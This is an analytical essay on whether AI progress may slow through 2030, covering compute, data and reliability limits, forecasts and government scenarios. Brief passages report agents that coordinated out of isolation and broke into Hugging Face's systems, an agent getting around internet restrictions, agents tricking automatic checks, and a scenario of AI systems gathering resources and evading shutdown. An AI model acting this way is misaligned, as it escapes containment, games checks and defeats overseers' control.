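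Ruthenis thought that software agents failed on sufficiently complex codebases because they could not keep to a goal when the work was far from familiar patterns. Larger models would know more patterns, which would hide this weakness without removing it. He expected language models to be useful tools in the 2030s, but not broad agents or independent engineers ten times as productive as today's. Those would require a different approach to AI, which might arrive within 5 to 15 years.

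He also argued that a truly general system would not need so much help, and that if language models had the beginnings of real autonomy, even the simple agent programs of 2023 would have brought it out. This argument is weak because people also work much better with good tools, tests and organisation, and that doesn't mean they lack general intelligence.

Ruthenis had accused believers of desperately wanting language models to matter, and one commenter replied that more people desperately want them not to. Another objected that the achievements that would change his mind, such as solving coding or making human decision-makers unnecessary, would already amount to human-level AI. If so, evidence against his view would come too late to serve as a warning. A third commenter defended him, saying that nobody understands intelligence or the inner workings of these models well enough to name reliable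 earlier signs.

Later events have supported some of these predictions more than others. The Bun port is hard to reconcile with Ruthenis's prediction that progress on codebases would stall. FeatureBench results also count somewhat against the idea that agents mainly recall old solutions. If they did, they should do better on older features, which have had more time to enter training data, but Zhou and colleagues found that performance depended heavily on how much code a feature required and little on its age.

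Ruthenis made one major exception, saying that if AI systems solved mathematics, he would not know what to expect and his other predictions might fail. The FrontierMath result does not clearly meet this condition, since he already thought the benchmark would probably be solved by the end of 2025. His claim that skills will not spread beyond areas where results are easy to check remains the most plausible.

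### How much of the scenario survives

Coding has become one of the most successful uses of AI, and agents can make very large changes when they have an exact specification or an older program to copy. The original scenario, in which agents succeeded at small exercises and failed at real programming, is no longer a reasonable description.

A more limited version is still credible, in which people still decide what software should do, judge whether it is good enough and take responsibility for it over time. Releases have grown much less than code, and OpenAI's agents still need help with many of the company's own research tasks. But this version is harder to test. METR's reviewers and Cognition's graders judged code soon after an agent wrote it. Nobody in these studies left an agent in charge for a year and then measured how hard the software had become to change.

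It is also unclear how far progress in coding will transfer to other work. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as state of the art in professional work and computer use, but this is the company's assessment of its own product. METR still found weaknesses in judgement in its November tests. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Those answers partly reflect slow adoption and cover years when the models were much weaker, so they cannot show that progress in coding will fail to transfer.

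The skills that matter for an intelligence explosion are those used in AI research. AI laboratories have automatic checks for many experiments, engineers who can write precise specifications, and strong reasons to pay for both. Agents may therefore be able to run much of a laboratory's software well before they can run a shop's. If agents remain poor at general software work, this would prevent an explosion only if choosing research questions and interpreting results continue to require the kind of judgement they lack in that work.

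## Which limit would bind first

Compute, data and reliability limit different activities, so which one would bind first depends on whether the goal is to train the next model, keep the research feedback loop going, or sell agents' work.

| | Compute | Data | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the next model | Sets the size of the largest run | Limits what a larger model can learn | Little direct effect |
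| The research loop | Caps research if experiments must grow with frontier models | Weak limit, because agents can test many ideas automatically | People still have to choose questions and interpret results |
| Paid use of agents | Limits how much work agents can do at once | Keeps agents weak where results are hard to check | Customers have to check the work |
| Earliest date in an estimate | 2028 for training runs; already short for serving customers | 2026, with a median of 2028 | Already a limit |
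| First visible sign | Higher chip rents and usage limits, then slower growth in training runs | Progress continues in mathematics and code but fades elsewhere | Agents produce more, but finished work rises much less |
| Possible relief | More efficient chips and algorithms, outside finance | Synthetic data, checked tasks, images and video | Cheaper checks, agents that notice their own mistakes |

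For training, compute and data could run short at almost the same time. If training runs grow fourfold each year, they would reach the low end of Epoch AI's 2024 power estimate in 2028 and use up the web's text about eight months later. Both estimates are far too uncertain to show which limit would come first. They also assume the same growth rate, so their agreement on 2028 is weaker evidence than it looks. Compute still seems more likely to run short first, because web text has more substitutes than chips do.

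The research loop currently depends most on human judgement. Infobae reports that Anthropic's staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that, in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

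Naam reports that on real work inside the companies, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. Estimates from benchmark scores are roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, but Naam argues that this explains at most a factor of ten.

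If agents overcame this limit, laboratories might next run short of time or compute for experiments. A laboratory that had to finish one three-month training run before starting the next could produce only four generations of models a year, however many AI researchers it had. Chan and colleagues suggest that it could instead keep improving the same model after its initial training, but they find it unclear how far that can go. METR saw no serious obstacle over the following twelve months, but this view is hard to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, as thezvi points out.

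In paid use, reliability and compute limit different markets. Anthropic's coding customers ran into usage limits in 2026, so a shortage of chips limited the work they already trusted agents to do. More chips would hardly increase demand where an employee needs 50 minutes to check an hour's work.

### How one shortage causes another

Cunningham and colleagues describe a second feedback loop, which runs through money. Better models earn more revenue, the revenue pays for more training compute and data, and these improve the next models. If investment rises in proportion to revenue, the strength of this loop is:

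response of revenue to capability × (response of capability to training compute + response of capability to data)

If the value is above 1, the loop could sustain acceleration even without faster research. In their calibration, ten times the training compute adds 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. As a rough estimate that leaves out data and falling chip prices, sustaining acceleration this way would require those 15 points to raise revenue tenfold, or about 17% per point, compounded.

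Recent revenue growth is near that level. If the frontier gained 14 points a year, OpenAI's reported revenue grew about 13% per point between February and September 2026, and Anthropic's grew about 27% per point over the first seven months of the year. But these figures overstate the effect of better models, because revenue also grows when customers adopt models that already exist. Todd adds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI and may now grow only as fast as the rest of the field.

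Unreliable agents weaken the first link in this chain. If customers still have to check all of the agents' work, a more capable model may bring in little more revenue than the last one. If each point raised revenue by 8% instead of 17%, ten times the compute would bring in only 3.2 times the revenue, and investors would have to cover the difference or accept slower growth in compute.

A very large data centre takes two to three years to plan and build, so a cut in investment in 2027 might not slow the growth of computing power much until 2029. Until then, laboratories would keep receiving chips ordered before the cut. Compute could therefore grow rapidly while revenue disappoints, and an observer could wrongly conclude that the two are unrelated.

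Investors could react much faster than builders. Yoshua Bengio considers a stall unlikely, but he warned that the field might hit an unforeseen difficulty, which could cause a financial crash because many people investing trillions expect progress to continue at its current pace. Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* also describes how some companies finance their own customers. Nvidia pledged up to $100 billion to OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips. A crash could therefore turn a temporary technical problem into a long shortage of money.

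Early signs of weak demand can mislead, however. In January 2026, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* cited a US Census Bureau survey in which the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen one percentage point to 11%. But Anthropic's revenue then grew more than fivefold by May. A count of users doesn't measure how much each one spends, and a programmer who runs agents all day can use far more computing power than someone who asks a chatbot a few questions.

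The dependence can also run the other way, because a laboratory with more compute can use it to produce training data and improve reliability. It can generate practice problems, test the answers, and train on those that pass. It can also run more checks on the model's output when customers use it. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks, and another model reviews the results and catches half of the failures without rejecting any good work. Then 89% of the accepted results are correct. A second reviewer that independently catches half of the remaining failures raises this to 94%, and a third to 97%.

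Making the reviews independent is difficult. If the reviewers misread the customer's request in the same way as the agent, adding more of them helps little. But where the checks work, they replace an employee's time with computing power that gets cheaper every year, and more reliable agents then bring in revenue for more compute. This loop between reliability, revenue and compute could therefore help laboratories escape a general slowdown, although it could also cause one if agents remained unreliable.

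### What forecasters expect

Some forecasts have changed sharply since October 2026. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of a rapid takeoff, now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

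The group's main reason was METR's study of Anthropic. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of the group's model. The group then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

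| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Original model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated research | Late 2027 |
| Extending people's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

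The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent, because several use Anthropic's figures. People also tend to misjudge how much AI helps them. Extending a trend assumes that no new limit will appear, so it cannot show that none will. The first method gives a slower forecast when its model must also match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May.

Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the recent acceleration. Their finding doesn't necessarily contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute. But if Imas and Garicano are right, the acceleration depends more on money than the AI Futures forecast implies, and a financing limit would matter sooner.

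Others who take short timelines seriously are less certain. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised if there were still none by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slowed development. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls this view an outlier and reports that even most of the AI safety community expects such extreme risks to be years away.

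Forecasts from before the METR study cover a much wider range, partly because they concern different events:

- The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave a median date of 2050 for AI that beats a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This date assumes that such AI arrives before 2100, as its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 2047.
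- On the forecasting site Metaculus, the July 2026 estimates were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system.
- Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI system building its successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028, as The Decoder reported in May.
- In a 2025 METR pilot study, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress before the end of the decade. The median superforecaster gave 8%.
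- Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027, in a discussion of his work on AI and compute on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Many of these forecasts are compatible. Clark could be right about automated research without an explosion following, if each AI system were only slightly better than the last. Broad professional ability could also arrive long after automated AI research if other fields lack the data and ways to check results. METR's estimate for Anthropic, which ranges from 1.3 to 3, makes the threefold acceleration seem less unlikely than it did in 2025. But the estimate covers only one company, and the acceleration would have to spread to others and last.

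Even the AI Futures Project expected progress to slow, before counting any help from AI, because training compute and the number of researchers would grow more slowly (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). The group therefore disagrees with Ord mainly about whether automated research will arrive in time to make up for that slowdown.

### Earlier claims that progress had hit a wall

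In November 2024, many people in Silicon Valley thought progress was levelling off. Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence’s meteoric rise beginning to slow?* reported that industry insiders were starting to acknowledge weaker gains from more computing power and data. One main argument for a slowdown was that the supply of text is finite. The long-standing critic Gary Marcus called it "a fantasy" that continued scaling would turn language models into human-level AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that "there is no wall".

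The general claim was wrong, since the Epoch Capabilities Index was already rising faster than before. But a narrower claim in the same article has held up better. Scott Stevenson, who runs the legal software company Spellbook, said some laboratories had focused too much on feeding models more language. The switch to reinforcement learning soon supported his view, since it showed that another method was available when adding more language had become less rewarding.

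Similar doubts returned after GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, then faded when Google released its Gemini 3 models in November. A single release is poor evidence for or against them, since the company may have chosen a cheaper model or made a mistake that its competitors avoided.

Several forecasts have also been too cautious. In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, as she recounts on Planned Obsolescence. Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That estimate covered more than half of the 2.3 doublings her forecast required for the whole year. Cotra then raised her forecast to over 100 hours. Another AI researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected AI to speed up progress by a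 factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

Forecasts of very fast progress have missed too. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Their group also moved its forecasts back and forth. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because a one-year time horizon at 80% success was judged to be enough, instead of three years. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what horizon automated coding requires, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

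This record is a good reason to distrust claims that a shortage of one input must stop progress. Anyone who makes another such claim should explain why laboratories can't find a substitute, as they did in 2024. They should also give a number and a date, such as "the index will rise by less than seven points in 2028", because a vague claim like "progress is slowing" is compatible with almost any result.

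Earlier episodes don't show that the next claim of a limit will be false. There have been only a few, and computing power was growing several-fold a year in all of them. If that growth slows after 2028, laboratories will no longer have the rapid increases that helped them get past earlier difficulties. The switch to reinforcement learning also took unusually little compute, and the forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that horizon growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable part of compute spending. Todd similarly raises the possibility that Claude Mythos's large improvement came from an increase in training compute that Anthropic can't keep repeating.

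### When a pause looks like a limit

Laboratories can also slow down on purpose. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September it paused other training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got around internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier reinforcement learning environments.

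Short pauses are almost impossible to see in public measurements. At 14 index points a year, a two-week pause means about half a point less progress, and the seven weeks between OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and its release of GPT-6.2 Astra would mean at most two points less. A six-month pause would mean seven points less, which in that year's data would look exactly like a slowdown to half the usual pace.

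A worldwide shortage of chips or data should affect most leading laboratories, while a voluntary pause may affect only one, so comparing companies would help to distinguish the two. This comparison would not help if the whole industry agreed to pause, or if a setback led several companies to pause at once.

Unreleased models are a better guide than released ones to whether the technology has reached a limit, because a company can delay a release while its internal models keep improving. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express, and METR's estimate of the acceleration relies partly on them.

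Spending can help distinguish a pause in training from a technical limit. A company that pauses uses less compute for training and makes less progress, while one at a technical limit may spend as much as before, or more, and still gain less. Recovery should also differ depending on why training stopped. If a company stopped training for six months but kept buying chips at a rate that quadruples its compute every year, it would have twice as much compute when it resumed. By Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, so the company's next large run could recover more than half of the seven points it had lost. A company that stopped because it couldn't get chips would not have this extra compute.

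Outsiders usually can't see this information, and companies have reasons to misdescribe it. Calling a failed training run a safety pause might reassure investors. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its base models had changed. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI proposed this as a way to help pace the industry. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. If perplexity stopped falling while training compute kept rising, that would point to a limit in pre-training. If both stopped changing together, a pause or a compute shortage would be the more likely explanation. The measure would miss a limit in reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress.

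Independent evaluators with access to internal records could fill some of that gap. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access, according to Mother Jones, and Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI will also allow some form of embedded evaluator. But companies decide who gets access and can redact the evidence, as Anthropic did. For outsiders to distinguish a pause from a limit, evaluators would need to publish at least how much compute went into training and whether the resulting models improved.

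## Published scenarios of slower progress to 2030

Several organisations have described in detail what slower AI progress might look like. Each scenario is a possible future against which governments can test their plans, not a forecast. The two sets made for governments, one from the OECD and one from the British government, assign no probabilities, so they are not evidence that a slowdown is likely. But they describe AI capabilities in 2030 fairly concretely, so readers can compare them with what AI systems already do in 2026.

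### Stall and slowdown in the OECD paper

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They reviewed evidence available up to October 2025, interviewed nine experts, including Yoshua Bengio, and extended past trends to mid-2030. A larger OECD expert group then reviewed the scenarios. The team found too little evidence to rule out any of the four. The interviewees expected capabilities for 2030 that matched the slowing and continuing scenarios, but some also considered a stall plausible.

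In Progress Stalls, frontier capabilities level off soon after 2025. AI systems can do many tasks that take people hours, but they need detailed instructions and careful review. They still invent facts, learn little from experience and lose track of long tasks. Hobbs and colleagues compare this with passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off at about 500 knots around 1960. Air travel kept growing after that, and the use of AI also keeps spreading in this scenario.

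The stall could happen if larger models and more reasoning training stop helping, if chips or data run short, or if investors pull out. Public opposition or government policy could also hold development back. But Hobbs and colleagues give two reasons to doubt a complete stall: researchers will probably find some better algorithms within five years, and even disappointing returns on larger models should bring small improvements.

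Two variants of this scenario allow progress in one area while the rest stalls. In "AI as a Narrow Tool", reinforcement learning makes systems better at coding, mathematics and a few specialised jobs, such as supporting medical diagnosis, but they still cannot link tasks to reach a larger goal. In "Simple AI Agents", systems get better at judging their own progress and picking out relevant information. They can do simple computer tasks with acceptable reliability, and more complex ones in software engineering, but they remain poor at solving unfamiliar problems.

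In the Progress Slows scenario, the field has already made its easiest discoveries, as happened with antibiotics after the 1960s, and each increase in scale brings a smaller improvement. Systems still improve markedly by 2030. They complete well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, often about as reliably as a person would, and reason at a researcher's level in mathematics and science. People still have to define the tasks and review important decisions.

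Hobbs and colleagues also estimate the length of task that systems could complete with a 50% success rate, starting from METR's measurements. They assume that this length doubles once more and then stops growing in Progress Stalls, and that each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before in Progress Slows. If the first doubling in Progress Slows takes seven months, the fifth takes twenty months.

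| Kind of task | Starting point | Progress Stalls, 2030 | Progress Slows, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 137 minutes | 4 hours | 2 days |
| Difficult mathematics | 119 minutes | 3 hours | 17 days |
| Using a computer | 1.8 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
| Navigating websites | 2.5 minutes | 4 minutes | 1 hour |
| Driving without human help | 93 minutes | 3 hours | 10 hours |

The days in this table appear to be 24 hours long, because the paper counts a month as 43,830 minutes. Two days of software engineering would then be 48 hours of work, more than a normal working week. The last column shows the effect of a 30% slowdown, a figure chosen as an illustration rather than a forecast.

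### Two British scenarios with the same capability

In *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the Government Office for Science, which advises the British government, updates a set of scenarios it first developed in 2023. For the first set, it chose five major uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, giving 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 version also has five scenarios, but it separates job losses from adoption, making six uncertainties, and scores each from 1 to 5. It leaves out any action by the British government so that officials can use the scenarios to test possible policies.

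Progress slows after 2028 in two of the five scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier. The office describes AI capabilities in almost the same words for both. In these scenarios, AI systems write nearly all code and outperform experts in fields where a computer can check the results. They match a competent human assistant on well-defined tasks but remain weak at original ideas and open-ended work, and still need a person to step in occasionally. They speed up AI research without fully automating it.

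| Uncertainty (scored 1 to 5) | Slow Burn | Open Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 |
| Spread of access and competition | 3 | 5 |
| Security | 4 | 2 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 |
| Job losses | 1 | 3 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 |

A capability score of 1 is the lowest plausible outcome for 2030, but the office expects even that to be well above the level of 2026. In Slow Burn, progress slows because of limited computing power, the limits of current model designs and a lack of data for specialised work. In Open Frontier, an international conflict disrupts the supply of chips.

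Much of the difference in disruption comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. In Open Frontier, the best of them come close to the best closed models. Companies adapt them cheaply, run them with less computing power and give them a lot of access and autonomy. New firms built around AI put pressure on established ones, and companies in technology, finance and professional services lay off junior staff and some middle managers. In Slow Burn, companies are more cautious because of public opposition and concerns about legal liability and reliability. Job losses there mostly affect the most junior roles, sometimes only because companies hire fewer people.

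Open-weight models also make misuse easier, because users can remove the safeguards and developers cannot monitor what people do with the models. In Open Frontier, attackers generally outpace defenders. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and evade attempts to shut them down. In Slow Burn, defenders mostly keep up because AI also helps them find and fix security flaws.

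The larger difference between the scenarios is how much autonomy organisations give to equally capable systems. Cheap models cannot be the whole explanation, because AI is also affordable in Slow Burn, where open-weight models have partly caught up and a shortage of computing power does not limit adoption. If an agent can only prepare payments, an employee still has to approve each one. Letting the agent send them too may mean the company no longer needs that employee, but a mistake or an attack can then cost the company money directly.

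The two scenarios differ partly because the office scored capability, adoption and security separately and wanted a varied set. They show how similar technology could plausibly lead to very different amounts of disruption, but they are not evidence about which outcome is more likely.

### A plateau that depends on one training run

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios are arranged by how fast AI improves and how few organisations control the most advanced systems. The method draws on earlier scenario work by the research organisation RAND, the oil company Shell and the UN's climate panel.

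CFG's Plateau scenario starts in mid-2025 and combines several of the limits on progress. High-quality text runs short, and synthetic data proves expensive and ineffective. Developers train agents with automatic checks, but each field needs its own, and agents learn to trick the checks instead of mastering the tasks. A trade war and an economic downturn make investors less willing to pay for larger models. Companies turn to smaller models that run on phones and laptops, and to specialised products.

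In early 2027, a fictional company called FrontierAI makes a last attempt, training a model with five times as much compute as any earlier public model. In the first ending, the model is only slightly more reliable. AI shares fall sharply and many start-ups close, but the slower pace gives people time to adapt. By 2029, AI is a cheap and ordinary tool.

In the second ending, the training run succeeds, ending the plateau by late 2027. A competitor soon releases the parameters of a similarly capable model, and outsiders remove its safeguards without making it less capable. Criminals then use it for ransomware attacks on companies and local governments. The harm resembles that in Open Frontier but follows a sudden jump in capability. CFG's two endings illustrate that a plateau may last only until someone tries a larger run or a better method.

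The scenario's dates have already proved wrong. In the scenario, a shortage of investment stops companies from training ever-larger models by late 2026. In reality, investment by the largest cloud companies and the Epoch Capabilities Index were both still rising rapidly. CFG was right that agents would learn to trick automatic checks, as METR found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The causes of the scenario's plateau could still produce one later.

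### When adoption sets the pace

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades even if models keep improving quickly. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their factories around many smaller motors and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to need similar changes. They expect hospitals and other organisations where mistakes are dangerous to adopt it especially slowly, and they argue that much of the knowledge needed for a job comes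 only from doing it. They also expect people to stay in control, with more and more jobs consisting of directing and supervising AI.

In a follow-up guide in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor corrected the common misreading that "normal" means unimportant. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Kapoor later co-authored Rabanser and colleagues' study of agent reliability, which measured one of the obstacles to adoption.

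The writer Scott Alexander objected in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply published by the AI Futures Project, that AI is already spreading unusually fast because professionals can start using a chatbot without waiting for their employers to reorganise. In a joint article in November 2025, members of the project and the two Princeton researchers agreed, among other things, that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether and when AI will reach that level.

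The argument about adoption is strongest for the wider economy, where most executives in the survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues reported no effect on productivity or employment. It is much weaker for AI laboratories such as Anthropic, which came to write most of its code with AI in under a year and a half. Laboratories have expert users and can change their own procedures, so they can use AI for research before hospitals or banks adopt it. Slow adoption could still hold back an intelligence explosion by limiting the revenue that pays for research compute.

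### The scenarios side by side

The table describes 2030, except for CFG's scenario, which ends in 2029, and *AI as Normal Technology*, which covers several decades.

| Scenario | What AI systems can do | What slows progress | How widely people use AI | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD: Progress Stalls | Roughly what they could do in 2025 | Technical limits, less investment or public opposition | Use keeps spreading, with much human help | Not described |
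| OECD: AI as a Narrow Tool | Harder coding and mathematics, but no long chains of tasks | New skills do not carry over to other fields | Specialised tools | Not described |
| OECD: Simple AI Agents | Simple computer tasks and more complex software tasks | General ability stalls, though agents improve | Agents do routine tasks for users | Not described |
| OECD: Progress Slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | Easy discoveries run out and scaling helps less | Useful assistants, with human review | Not described |
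| British: Slow Burn | Nearly all coding, but weak open-ended work | Limited compute, model designs and data | Widely, with little autonomy | Losses mostly in junior roles |
| British: Open Frontier | Almost the same as in Slow Burn | Conflict disrupts chip supply | More deeply, with considerable autonomy | Layoffs of junior staff and some managers |
| CFG: Plateau, first ending | Good specialised work, but limited general agents | Data, weak checks and lack of investment | Part of everyday life by 2029 | Little detail, but people have time to adapt |
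| *AI as Normal Technology* | No fixed level | Progress can continue, but adoption is slow | Spreads over decades | Work shifts towards supervising AI |

The OECD scenarios concern capability, so they leave out jobs. In a separate paper, the OECD (2026) links the same AI capability scales to occupations but notes that the actual effects will depend on adoption, regulation and how organisations change.

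### What current systems already do

The OECD paper appeared on 3 February 2026, and its lowest level for software engineering, the four hours that Progress Stalls gives for 2030, was out of date within weeks. That month, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours. Even the lower bound of METR's confidence interval, 5.3 hours, was above four hours.

Part of the error comes from an old starting point of 137 minutes, which Hobbs and colleagues used in their calculation although they give GPT-5's horizon as 217 minutes elsewhere in the paper. But models also improved faster than any steady trend in the paper. Counting from October 2025, the Progress Slows path would reach a 16-hour horizon around the end of 2027. Progress Continues, which keeps the seven-month doubling time, would reach it in mid-2027, but Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours by May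 2026.

The next table compares other descriptions of 2030 with the evidence from 2026.

| Description of 2030 | Scenario | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Some university-level mathematics | Progress Stalls | Exceeded, judging by GPT-6 Astra's result on FrontierMath |
| Complex software tasks done by agents | Simple AI Agents | Largely met where the instructions are precise, as in the Bun port |
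| Researcher-level reasoning in mathematics | Progress Slows | Probably met for problems whose answers a computer can check |
| Software tasks of 48 hours, half the time | Progress Slows | Unknown: METR's measurements are unreliable above 16 hours |
| Reliability close to a person's on many tasks | Progress Slows | Doubtful: agents still behave inconsistently and often misjudge their own success |
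| Nearly all code written by AI | Both British scenarios | Close at some companies, including Anthropic and Google |
| AI research accelerated but not fully automated | Both British scenarios | Met at Anthropic, according to METR |

These comparisons rely heavily on benchmarks. If the four hours in Progress Stalls referred to ordinary work, current systems might not have reached even that level, judging by OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks. But the OECD figure comes from METR's benchmark, so METR's newer results are the fairest comparison.

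The later a plateau starts, the higher its level. Finished models do not get worse, so if frontier progress stopped now, the best systems of 2030 would still have a horizon of at least 16 hours. Hobbs and colleagues allow for one more doubling before the stall, which would raise the horizon to at least 32 hours, eight times their own figure for a stall and two thirds of the 48 hours in Progress Slows. In software, a complete stall that began today would therefore look much more like their slowdown than their stall. The best models would still exist after a financial crash, though they might become too expensive for many customers.

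This minimum has not risen equally for every skill. The OECD paper also rates AI on nine scales, where 5 is human level, and its 2030 scores in Progress Stalls are the ratings from November 2024. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* acknowledged in 2025 that these ratings needed updating. New ratings would probably be higher for problem solving. But under the OECD's criteria, a system reaches a level only if it shows most of the required abilities consistently and reliably, so longer time horizons would not automatically raise its scores for social interaction or for monitoring its own reasoning. Longer time horizons are even weaker evidence of what robots can do.

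The British scenarios are based on newer evidence and have a higher minimum, but the timing of their slowdown is hard to reconcile with the AI capabilities they describe. If the time horizon doubled every 196 days until the end of 2028, it would grow from 16 hours to about 490 hours, or 12 working weeks. In both slow scenarios, however, AI systems in 2030 complete tasks that take people days. The office may have meant tasks that systems complete reliably. At 80% success, the horizon would be between one and three working weeks, based on the gap between METR's 50% and 80% horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the office meant 50% success, the slowdown would have to begin around early 2027 to keep the horizon near one working week.

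## Jobs, investment and security if progress slows

If frontier models stopped improving quickly, much of their economic effect would probably still be to come, because most firms have barely begun to use existing models. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI in any business function. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the bureau, puts the share at 18% around the end of 2025, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. In *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported that the share had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months.

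Employees are ahead of their employers in using AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a November 2025 survey in which about 41% of people used generative AI for work. If the share of firms using AI keeps rising by six percentage points a year, it will reach half in 2031. If adoption instead follows the S-shaped curve of many earlier technologies, it could reach half around the end of 2029. Either path could continue without better models, but both projections extrapolate from a short period, and a firm can report using AI even if it uses it for very little.

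### Gains from reorganising work

Organisations can use AI without profiting from it. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). At organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% of respondents said agents had moved beyond the pilot stage, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Eight in ten respondents who used AI at work said it made them more productive, but only 37% of all respondents said it had increased their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025.

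One likely reason, as with software releases, is that an agent speeds up only some steps of a process. Suppose an insurance claim takes two hours of work, split across three desks, and spends four days waiting between them. An agent that halves the work saves an hour, but the customer still waits four days. If the insurer lets an agent settle simple claims that pass fixed checks and sends only the rest to people, most customers may not have to wait at all. The insurer may not need a better model to do this, but it has to decide who can approve a payment and who is liable for mistakes.

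The McKinsey survey fits this explanation. About 6% of respondents credited AI with at least 5% of their organisation's profit and described its value as significant. Nearly three quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned their work processes, compared with a quarter of the others. But the group has only 92 people, all of whom judged their own results, and well-managed companies may be better at both redesigning work and making money. McKinsey also sells advice on this kind of redesign.

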